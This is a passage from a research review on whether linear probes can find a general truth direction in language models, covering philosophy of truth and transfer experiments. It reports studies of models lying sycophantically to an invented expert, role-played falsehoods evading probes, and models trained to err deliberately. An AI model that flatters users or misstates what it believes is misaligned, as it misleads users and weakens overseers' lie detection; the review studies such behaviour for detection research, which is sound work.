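This is a sensible standard for deciding what to call a belief, but it is no reason to expect models to meet it. The rule for where to look would also need testing, and applying it to counterfactual history would be another case of transfer.

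### Reasons to expect several features, or none

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Burns soon after the argument appeared. Christiano agreed that a good predictor would continue a list of correct answers with another correct answer. He also agreed that it would represent truth in some sense. His doubt was about how simple that representation would be to decode. The argument runs roughly like this:

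- Training pushes a network to use whatever it knows to give the answer with the lowest loss, where loss measures how badly it predicts.
- Label-free methods and simple probes find truth only if "report the truth" is a simpler rule than "give the answer that minimises loss".
- When a model understands things that people don't, there is less reason to expect it to represent a sentence about them simply.
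- So a simple probe may stop finding truth once claims go beyond human knowledge.

For example, a model might represent an economy in detail. To judge whether a recession would have been milder without a rise in interest rates, it might need many steps of computation using that representation. What most economists say about the recession may be available in one step. A linear probe would find the economists' opinion easily and might miss the result of the longer computation.

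Christiano still thought it more likely than not that truth stays simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level. If a linear probe can read truth, he thought, truth should be much simpler than a feature calculated to look like it, and stricter consistency checks should remove most other candidates. Burns expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment, and asked what relevant difference there might be between the two. One possible answer is that text constantly reveals sentiment, because people who like a film go on to praise it, but seldom reveals whether a claim beyond human knowledge is true.

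Burns raised a different worry, which Christiano found the most serious. A model might represent a great deal about the world without connecting it to sentences. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, has concepts that go beyond human ones but are unconnected to language. A probe can read only what the network computes while it processes a sentence, and the network may not compute whether the sentence is true if doing so doesn't help prediction enough. Burns answered that researchers could use prompts or changes in training to make truth relevant. Burns also thought it would be much easier to get a model to evaluate whether a sentence is true than to get it to output the answer. Christiano was more concerned about models that no longer have human text to tie their beliefs to human sentences.

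The training objective suggests a further reason for doubt, again by inference and not from an experiment:

- Initial training changes a network only through its success at predicting text.
- On some questions, no text ever reveals the answer, and writers can only give their opinions.
- On those questions, a network that has worked out the truth predicts the text no better than one that has worked out only what people will say.
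- So training gives the network no direct reason to represent the truth about them.

Suppose 80% of authors in some setting say that the Soviet Union would have survived without Reagan. A network predicting what they say minimizes its loss by giving that view a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.50 (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what the author says). If the network correctly worked out that the Soviet Union would have collapsed anyway and gave that view 0.2 instead, its loss would be 1.33. To minimize loss, its output therefore has to follow opinion, whatever it computes internally. For measles counts, working out the truth lowers the loss, so the same objective could produce S.

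This argument rules out only a direct reason for a network to represent truth on questions that never resolve. A network with a general method for evaluating claims might apply it to the Reagan question anyway, because switching it off would bring no benefit. Opinion can also contain information about truth, if experts respond to evidence. But the argument explains why later training on outcomes, like that of Turtel and colleagues, may not help much with such questions, since that training directly rewards correct answers only on questions that resolve.

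### Beliefs in fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis (1982) argued that one person's beliefs can be divided into fragments, and used his own as an example. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis did not believe their conjunction, or everything that follows from a contradiction. He concluded that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all operated at once. When he put the three beliefs together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

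On this account, an inference from several premises can fail, even if it only joins two beliefs with "and", because the premises may come from different fragments and no fragment may contain the conclusion. An inference from a single belief avoids this problem. This weakens the argument from inferential links, since a model could accept a theory when it processes political essays, reject the theory's prediction when it processes statistics, and never connect the two.

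Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain what a person does, we need to know both what information the person has and under what conditions they can access it. Someone stuck on a word puzzle may have the answer in their vocabulary and still be unable to produce it. In the abstract, they propose describing a mind with an "access table", which assigns a batch of information to each purpose. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop this into a theory of decisions, with a separate set of probabilities for each kind of choice. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues more generally that fragmented models are better than a single unified body of belief at handling information that is available for some purposes and not others.

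An access table for a language model might have one row for forecasting a count and another for continuing an opinion column. The model could have a good answer to a counterfactual question when forecasting but give the conventional answer when continuing the column. A single probe could read both answers correctly, since both might be represented in the same form. The problem would then be which answer the prompt elicits, and researchers could test for it by asking the same question in several settings. If the chosen feature's value for the Reagan claim is 0.3 in a forecasting prompt and 0.8 in a newspaper column, its output on that question depends on the setting at least as much as on the facts.

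Fragmentation may not explain every such failure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who has all the relevant information but hasn't put it together, and doesn't see that a move allows an easy checkmate. Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising for such cases, but still a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach, which explains limited access by how a mind processes its representations. Christiano's worry is closer to the rival approach, because a model could keep all its knowledge in one place and still need a long computation to judge a sentence.

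### Several ways of being true

Lewis's fragments are divisions within a mind, whereas pluralists about truth hold that truth itself may differ between subject matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012), the usual argument starts from the failure of any one theory of truth to fit every case. A statement about a ladder is plausibly true because it corresponds to how things are. This is less plausible for statements about law or comedy, where truth might consist in fitting with other accepted claims. If truth always consists in something substantial, and no single candidate fits all subject matters, then it consists in different things in different ones. Moderate pluralists think that all truths also share some general truth property, which strong pluralists deny.

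Michael Lynch and Crispin Wright pioneered pluralism about truth, according to a survey Lynch co-wrote. Wright proposed early on that any concept of truth has to satisfy some basic principles, such as that to assert something is to present it as true. What makes a claim true can then vary by subject. But Wright (2013), in *A Plurality of Pluralisms*, also insists that philosophers who looked for a general analysis of truth were not making a clumsy mistake. Any account of different kinds of truth has to take seriously the appearance that there is one thing to analyse. Lynch's account does so by defining truth as a role. A claim is true if it has some property that plays the truth role in its subject, and that property might be correspondence in chemistry and coherence in law.

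An objection that goes back to Quine and Sainsbury is that the differences lie in the subjects, not in truth. The difference between "this tree is an oak" and "burning live cats is cruel" may come entirely from the difference between trees and cruelty. The encyclopedia compares this to football, where players can score in many ways but there is only one kind of goal.

Pluralism about truth would not settle how many truth features a language model has. A network could use a single feature for claims that are true in different ways, or several features even if truth is always the same property. Lynch's account suggests a mixed design, in which the network assesses claims about chemistry and law by different means but records both results in one shared feature.

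Pluralists also disagree about a property that is easy to define. If there are several ways of being true, then "true in at least one of these ways" seems to describe a general kind of truth. Some pluralists reply that this is a mere list, and that the things on it have nothing in common. A probe can produce a similar list. Suppose a network stores truth about measles on one axis and truth about counterfactual history on another:

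| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Measles | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Counterfactual history | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

A probe along the direction (1, 1) classifies all four kinds of statement correctly, so λ, the combined error of the best single probe, is zero even though the network has two separate features. A probe fitted only to statements about measles would point along (1, 0) and give 0.5 to every historical statement.

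A label-free search over both subjects could also return the direction (1, −1), which classifies measles statements correctly and every historical statement incorrectly. This direction is as consistent and confident as (1, 1) because it only swaps true and false in history, and measles outcomes fit both equally well. If a network stored truth separately for ten subjects, outcomes in one subject would settle which end means "true" there and leave nine such choices open. Outcomes therefore might not supply Burns's few remaining bits.

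### Arguments that mix subjects

Christine Tappolet objects to pluralism by pointing to ordinary arguments that mix subjects. *Validity for Strong Pluralists* (Cotnoir 2013) gives an example: torture is wrong, and the United States tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib, so the United States did something wrong. One premise is moral and the other is descriptive, but the argument is valid. Philosophers usually define a valid argument as one that must preserve truth, so Tappolet asks which kind of truth this argument preserves. The pluralist can deny that such arguments are valid, accept a general kind of truth, or change the definition of validity. Tappolet thinks a general kind of truth would make the other kinds unnecessary.

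Pluralists have several replies. JC Beall proposed borrowing from logics with more than two truth values, in which some values are "designated" and an argument is valid if it preserves designation. Tappolet (2000), in *Truth Pluralism and Many-valued Logics*, answered that designation looks like a general kind of truth. Edwards (2009) argues that a conjunction such as "this cat is wet and funny" is true because each part is true in its own way, so the parts need no common truth property.

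Cotnoir offers a formal solution in which each claim gets a row of 0s and 1s, with one place for each subject. A simple claim has a 1 only if it is true in the way that suits its subject. An argument is valid if, however we assign the rows, the combined premises never have a higher number in any place than the conclusion does. Cotnoir proves that this gives classical propositional logic without requiring valid arguments to preserve a single truth property. Oddly, a moral truth joined by "and" to a descriptive truth gets 0 everywhere, just like a simple falsehood, because "and" multiplies the numbers in each place. Cotnoir handles mixed compounds in separate work.

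Tappolet's question suggests a test for language models. When a model reasons correctly from one moral premise and one factual premise, something about its treatment of both has to affect the conclusion. Researchers could check whether the feature they chose by outcomes is what does this. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a suitable technique from Marks and Tegmark, who changed a model's activations along a supposed truth direction and measured the effect on its true-or-false answers. A version for mixed arguments could go as follows:

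1. Find a candidate direction using only checkable factual statements.
2. Give the model an argument such as "Breaking a promise is wrong; the minister broke a promise; so the minister did something wrong."
3. While the model processes the moral premise, shift its activations along the factual direction, from the "true" end towards the "false" end.
4. Measure how much less probable the model now considers the conclusion.
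5. Repeat the shift on the factual premise, on a moral sentence that plays no part in the argument, and along random directions.

If shifting either premise lowers the conclusion by a similar amount, and the other shifts do little, the model probably uses one feature for both subjects. If only the shift on the factual premise lowers the conclusion, the direction is probably specific to factual claims. The test would also distinguish a shared feature from the artificial direction (1, 1) in the table. The factual direction there is (1, 0), so moving a statement about another subject along it would not change how the network classifies that statement.

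Researchers would need to compare mixed arguments with arguments that stay within one subject. If a model can't draw a purely moral conclusion from moral premises, its failure on mixed arguments isn't due to the mixing. Strollo (2024), in *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity*, gives a philosophical reason to look at single-subject arguments too. If moral and factual truth have nothing in common, then a purely moral argument and a purely factual one are valid in different senses, since each preserves a different property. A network might similarly use separate mechanisms for moral and factual reasoning and perform well with both.

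A failure on mixed arguments would be hard to interpret, because the model might use one truth feature everywhere but keep its moral and factual beliefs separate and never combine them, as Lewis did with his beliefs about a street and a railway. A correct conclusion would prove little without the shifts in activations. Tappolet herself observes that the rules of deduction work the same way for every kind of truth, so a model could apply them by recognising the argument's form.

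Mixed sentences can also supply a few labels in subjects that otherwise have none. "The government should tax wealth more heavily, and measles cases reached a billion last year" is false, and "The government should tax wealth more heavily, or Paris is in France" is true, whatever the right policy is. If the network represents whether such sentences are true along the same direction it uses for normative claims, they would show which end of that direction means "true". But unless the claims are linked in some other way, we know such a sentence's truth value only when the normative part doesn't affect it, so the sentence can't show whether a feature is right about wealth taxes.

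Theories are a more favourable case, because a false prediction can count against them. Suppose S gives a probability of 0.9 to a popular economic theory that by itself entails that inflation will exceed 5%, and inflation then stays at 2%. Because S tracks truth on inflation, it gives the prediction a low probability, which is inconsistent with giving the theory 0.9. T would avoid this inconsistency. Outcomes can therefore distinguish S from T, but only where conventional opinion conflicts with something that people have observed.

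Moral arguments offer no such check, because a consistent socialist and a consistent libertarian can agree on every measured fact about a wealth tax and still disagree about whether it is right. A model that represented either outlook in a single shared feature would also pass the test with shifted activations, because a consistent person who accepts the premises of a valid argument also accepts its conclusion, whether or not either is true.

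## Experiments that move a truth probe from one subject to another

Experiments can narrow the possibilities on a question that arguments about training can't settle, which is whether a language model has one general representation of truth or several local ones. A researcher fits a probe to labelled statements about one subject, freezes it, and tests it on a second labelled subject. If the probe still separates true statements from false ones, the two subjects share at least part of a truth direction. The second subject stands in for the unresolvable questions, but the researcher can check the probe's results against its labels.

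### Early transfers

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave early evidence for a truth direction shared across subjects. They wrote simple statements about city locations, number comparisons and Spanish words, and tested three LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The likelihood of the text can't explain all of this, because probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where the likely ending tends to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rated "France" the most probable country. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that, because they focused on simple, uncontroversial statements, they couldn't distinguish truth from being commonly believed or verifiable.

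A probe can also score well because the wording of a statement gives away its label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked for this by working out how well the input text alone predicts the labels. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies this way, one of them about truth. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

Negation was the first serious obstacle. The drop in accuracy on negated facts described earlier was reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). Probes fitted only to affirmative statements classified 37% to 41% of the negated facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. Contrast-Consistent Search also failed on this kind of data. Its two penalties fell almost to zero, but its accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%, usually because the probe had learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation,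 something that subtracting the average vectors was supposed to prevent.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a probe on more varied data helps it transfer. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. Training on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task raised average accuracy on those eight to about 70%, even though they came from three kinds of task left out of the training. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave about 65%. Adding more kinds of task generally helped, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. If the same holds for forecasting outcomes, a few outcomes from a new subject would be more useful than thousands more about measles and interest rates.

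### Seven tasks with nearly separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reported a more pessimistic result in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Their probes read the activations at the end of a model's own answer and predict whether that answer is correct. They tested three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematical word problems. Another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

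The probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly to biology and mathematics. To see why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). The researchers also fitted sparse probes, which use as few of the 3,584 activation values as possible. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their chosen values, compared with more than 30% for two general-knowledge datasets that transferred well.

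Training on a variety of tasks didn't solve the problem here. A probe fitted to six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then used labels from the seventh task, but only to choose the best weighted sum of the other six directions. The resulting probe still did worse than the one fitted to the seventh task, so at least part of the seventh direction can't be made by combining the other six. A more flexible probe, which routes each input among 16 small networks, did no better than a linear one.

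A researcher could respond to poor transfer by requiring a higher score before trusting an answer. Azizian and colleagues also tested this, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. An ordinary probe accepted 34% of the wrong answers and 52% of the correct ones. The most cautious method accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the correct ones.

More encouragingly, Azizian and colleagues found that a single probe fitted to all seven tasks did nearly as well as seven specialised probes, and so did a probe made by adding the specialised probes' weights. They treat this as further evidence that the directions are separate, because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another when added. The table with measles on one axis and counterfactual history on the other has the same arrangement, with the direction (1, 1) working for both. One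 probe can serve all seven tasks, so λ may be small, but a researcher with labels for only six of them would not find that probe.

### Layers, instructions and harder statements

Azizian and colleagues studied answers the models had written, but choosing a feature by outcomes requires a probe that reads statements the researcher supplies. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested probes of that kind on nine sets of statements. Six sets concern cities. The simplest has statements like "The city of Paris is in France", and the others add negations, conjunctions, or claims about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. The other three sets contain equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations. Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

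In the 32-layer Llama model they studied most closely, probes fitted to the simplest city statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, which means they ranked nearly every false negation above every true one. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature that would behave this way, the close association between two things. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France, which is true, or that it is not, which is false. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and one that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. The two were level at layer 12, and by the middle layers the second dominated.

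Reversing the output of a probe with an AUROC near 0 makes the probe almost perfect, but on unresolvable questions nobody would notice that it needed reversing. A label-free search could still reject this particular feature, because the feature would give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" and so fail the consistency requirement. That requirement would not rule out a feature that reverses between subjects but stays consistent within each.

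Instructions also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simplest city statements, the truth directions found with these instructions were almost at right angles to those found without them. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions. Instructions sometimes improved transfer too: probes fitted to equations with two operations transferred weakly to city statements without instructions, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that the format of the prompt can also matter. A probe fitted to plain text in Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.92 on statements in chat format at layer 56, but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A researcher who chooses a feature on forecasting questions should therefore keep the same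 layer and prompt format for the unresolvable ones, so that neither changes along with the subject.

Harder claims caused the most persistent failures. A probe fitted to claims about lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about lists of five, while a probe fitted to the five-city lists reached 0.82. Probes fitted to equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Counting caused problems for probes once a list had three cities.

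We would expect this from Christiano's argument about long computations, and most counterfactual questions take far more steps than counting cities. But the evidence is limited, because the harder statements were also longer and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models themselves could judge them correctly. Larger models might do better.

Even a small change of subject can matter. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of text collection both caused failures, while switching between formal and informal language left the truth direction largely intact.

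### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Some of these probes transfer almost perfectly, while others fail on a neighbouring task. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both findings are correct. On their account, a model contains general directions, directions that work in only one domain, and many in between, and a probe fitted to one domain may pick up a mixture of them.

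They tested this with five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true or acceptable item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

The first four types have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. Ying and colleagues generated these statements with Gemini 3 Pro and filtered them by hand. The 4,000 ethical items come from ETHICS, an existing dataset. For each of these items, the model reads a description of an action followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

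Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For the one on sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case that had the same question and biography, but in which the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. Overall, the model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time.

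The second dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, followed by true and false statements. They label the true statements as the lies because the user now expects falsehoods.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes fitted to any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four. A probe fitted to definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But the same probes scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lie, barely better than guessing. Probes from earlier studies also failed on the lies.

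The sycophancy result is the more worrying of the two. Ying and colleagues got much the same result when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. The sycophantic answers to those questions are wrong, so a probe that tracked truth should have given them low scores. The expectation-inverted result is harder to interpret. The labels in that dataset treat true statements as lies, so a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0. The score of 0.55 therefore suggests that the probes did not consistently follow either literal truth or the user's expectation.

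### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction

A probe can fail in a new domain even when a general truth direction exists. Suppose activations have two axes. True statements about measles sit at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so both axes separate true from false. For statements about history, the first axis is still 1 for true and −1 for false, but the second is 3 or −3 for reasons unrelated to truth.

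A probe fitted to the measles statements uses both axes and may point along (1, 2). Its score on a historical statement is the sum of 1 or −1 from the first axis and 6 or −6 from the second. The second axis always decides the sign, so the probe is right only half the time. Yet the direction (1, 0) classifies every statement in both subjects correctly. Training on measles did not favor (1, 0), because the second axis was just as reliable there and varied more.

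Ying and colleagues found evidence of this in Llama. They fitted one probe to all the domains together, including both kinds of lie, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. So there was a direction that worked across all these domains, but fitting a probe to only one domain had not found it.

They then looked for a better way to predict which transfers succeed. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all 8,192 dimensions of the activations equally, even though nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 200. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary. For probe directions a and b, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain, their measure is

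cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

For example, let two probes be a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted value is 0.995. The activations hardly vary along the second axis, so the two probes give almost the same scores to every statement.

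Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer performance (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it seems, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was fitted to the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores closely match it must also do well.

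The finding weakens one part of Azizian and colleagues' case. Directions that are nearly orthogonal by ordinary cosine similarity may still give similar scores, so low similarity is poor evidence that the model stores truth separately for each task. The finding does not affect their direct measurements of failed transfer.

The weighted measure predicts a probe's accuracy by comparing it with another probe already known to be accurate in the same domain. No such probe exists for unresolvable questions, such as those about counterfactual history. A researcher can still compute the measure for two candidate probes without labels, but it then gives the same sort of information as their disagreement rate, with the same limits.

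To show that directions of different generality exist side by side, Ying and colleagues separated them by repeated removal:

1. Fit a probe to labelled examples from all domains and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, then fit another probe to what remains. Repeat this to get several general directions, each at right angles to the others.
3. Do the same for directions shared by only some of the domains.
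4. Fit probes to one domain at a time, using whatever information is left.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. The next four were also highly accurate across all domains. After the removals, most of the directions fitted to a single domain were accurate in that domain and close to chance elsewhere.

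A second technique erases all the information that a linear probe could use to judge one type of truth. After Ying and colleagues erased a type, new probes for the other types were still nearly perfect on their own domains. These probes transferred to some of the remaining domains but not others, depending on which type had been erased. A simple mathematical model of these results put most of the weight on directions shared by three to six domains, and little on directions shared by all domains or specific to one.

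The main danger in choosing a truth direction by outcomes is picking one that works in several domains but not in all of them. Suppose a direction works for epidemics, elections, interest rates and energy production but not for counterfactuals. It would pass every transfer test between subjects whose questions resolve, so those tests would make it look general.

### Later training and steering

These directions can move when developers take a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Probes fitted to the four non-ethical truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the assistant versions. (These probes used different settings from those that scored 0.55.) In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues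 penalized large probe weights more strongly.

They suggest that this shift may help explain why assistant models are more sycophantic. The experiment shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. The size of the drop still matters for anyone choosing a feature, because a feature chosen on one version of a model may not work on the next, particularly on subjects where users have strong opinions and the model may have learned to agree with them.

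Not all later training has this effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether answers were correct, then applied a probe they had fitted before that training. The probe's accuracy on unseen tasks rose from about 70% to about 75%. The two results are compatible, because training a model to judge correctness rewards it for making truth easy to read, while training it to please users may not.

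Steering experiments test whether a model uses a direction, which a probe's accuracy can't show. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-8B's activations along different directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Shifts along domain-specific directions raised the ratio of correct to wrong by about 5% on average (0.05 in log ratio), while the shift along the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07).

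These effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions because many of them came from datasets of facts and the questions were factual too. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Looking at the two probabilities separately, Ying and colleagues found that the helpful directions mainly made wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both right and wrong answers more likely, but raised the probability of wrong answers more.

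Marks and Tegmark had found much larger effects in a different setting. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label Spanish translations as true or false, and shifted its activations along a direction found from statements about cities and the negations of those statements. For false translations, the shift closed 85% of the gap between the model's usual response to false statements and its response to true ones. This is good evidence that the model uses the same direction for both subjects when it is explicitly judging statements, but it doesn't show whether the model also uses that direction when it simply answers a question.

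As one possible explanation of their result, Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a sum of domain-specific directions and that only the specific directions affect what the model writes. Such a sum could still be useful for reading truth, but it would cover only the domains whose directions went into it, and a researcher needs labels from a domain to add its direction.

### Labels from every domain

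The main difficulty in applying this result to unresolvable questions is that Ying and colleagues found their general direction by fitting a probe to labelled examples from every domain on which they then tested it. To do the same for measles counts and counterfactual history, a researcher would need to know what would have happened without Reagan. The experiment shows that a general direction can exist, but not how to find one that covers a domain without labels.

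The obvious substitute is to use every domain that has labels and hope that the result generalizes to those that don't. Results so far are mixed. Liu and colleagues reached about 70% on unseen kinds of task this way, but Azizian and colleagues saw performance drop sharply on whichever task they left out. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

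There is also more than one general direction. Ying and colleagues extracted five, all at right angles to one another and accurate across every domain. Weighted sums of these five may well be accurate too, in which case the number of general directions would be effectively unlimited.

These directions can't differ much on the labelled domains. If two of them each classify 95% of the statements correctly, they must agree on at least 90%. This limit doesn't apply to a domain that wasn't used to find them. One direction might stay accurate on counterfactuals, like T, while another followed conventional opinion, like S. Outcomes would do little to distinguish them, because both do well on everything that resolves. If the five directions often disagreed on counterfactuals, that would at least show that being general across the labelled domains had not been enough.

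The choice of statements adds to the problem. To generate the empirical claims, Ying and colleagues asked for basic, widely known facts that are uncontroversial and easy to verify. The ethical items describe behaviour that most people would judge the same way, such as telling a jury the truth. None of them resembles a dispute over a wealth tax, which may have no correct label. A feature that tracked conventional opinion would do well on all five types, so good transfer among them supports T and S equally.

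Two of the datasets suggest that the shared feature is something other than literal truth. Probes fitted to empirical facts score the statement that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor as true, although it is literally false because Frodo doesn't exist. This may be a sensible way to treat fiction, but we would also expect it from a feature that tracks what an informed speaker would say in the context. The expectation-inverted data raise the same doubt about the joint probe. To do well on both those labels and ordinary statements, the probe has to favour true statements in most contexts and false ones after the instruction to be dishonest.

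Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, directly tested what transfers. A model's answers are usually correct when the model judges them correct, so a probe fitted to correctness may instead detect the model's judgement. Lu separated correctness from judgement by collecting cases where they conflict. In one example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and, when asked, says it believes the answer is correct. In the opposite case, the model gives a right answer and then rejects it.

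Lu used four models with up to 14 billion parameters and moved probes between mathematical problems and questions about film actors. Even probes fitted only to correctness labels ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87. A direction fitted to the model's judgement also transferred in all eight. When Lu tried to isolate a direction for correctness alone, that direction scored below 0.5 every time.

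This is partly good news for someone looking for the model's own belief, as Burns was, because a feature close to that belief seems to transfer between two very different subjects. But such a feature can be no more reliable than the model's judgement, which may simply repeat conventional opinion on unresolvable questions. The results also don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, because Lu kept only questions where a model had given both right and wrong answers and had judged them with high confidence.

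In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier studies on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. The failures were worst when the right and wrong answers were both given under the same character's prompt, because a probe then couldn't succeed just by recognising the character.

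The role-play study gives some reason for optimism. It found that the direction separating what people in a past era believed from what they rejected was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the model represents accepted opinion and truth separately, although the evidence is weaker if the angle was measured with ordinary cosine similarity. The study also raises the possibility that truth probes track coherence or likelihood instead of truth.

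Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data that separates truth from the properties that usually accompany it. Resolved questions can supply some of this data. A researcher can give extra weight to events that surprised most forecasters, or that the model judged wrongly, because a feature that follows opinion or the model's judgement will score worse on them. Counterfactual and normative questions can't supply such cases, since nobody can identify the ones on which opinion is wrong.

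## Tests on harder, future and answerless questions

Most transfer experiments used statements that were easy to check, whatever their subject. A feature chosen by the outcomes of resolved questions must generalize further, to questions that are harder, concern the distant future or have no answer at all. Researchers can test part of this generalization by trying a probe on hard questions whose answers they know but didn't use to train it.

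### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make known mistakes. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice but makes a systematic error when it contains Bob, such as accepting a sum if its first digit is one too high or taking the largest city in a region for its capital. They trained a "quirky" model for each combination of 12 sets of questions and eight base models, 96 in total.

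The researchers sorted each set by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The training labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to output" equally well, because the two are the same whenever Alice is in the prompt and differ only for Bob. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the one between T and S, except that here the researchers could see which description each probe followed.

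Most probes followed the truth. The best kind, which used labels and read the activations for both possible answers to each question, had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors averaged 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions averaged 0.87. The best probes recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. They recovered 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 40% on science questions.

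Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on the easy questions as it did at its best layer. If the best AUROC was 0.90, for example, they took the first layer to reach 0.88. Anyone choosing a feature by outcomes could apply this rule, since it needs no labels for the hard questions. But they proposed it after using such labels to see which layers transferred well, so although the rule finds the right layer for large sums, it may not do so for counterfactuals.

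The label-free probes gave the most direct support for choosing by outcomes. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered only 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions. But across layers and models, a label-free probe's AUROC on the easy questions predicted its AUROC on Bob's hard ones well. The prediction was much weaker for probes trained with labels. So a researcher who kept the label-free probe with the best easy score would usually have kept one that also did well on the hard questions. However, a researcher has to choose among probes within a single model, and some of this pattern may come from pooling the models, since a better model may do better on both sets.

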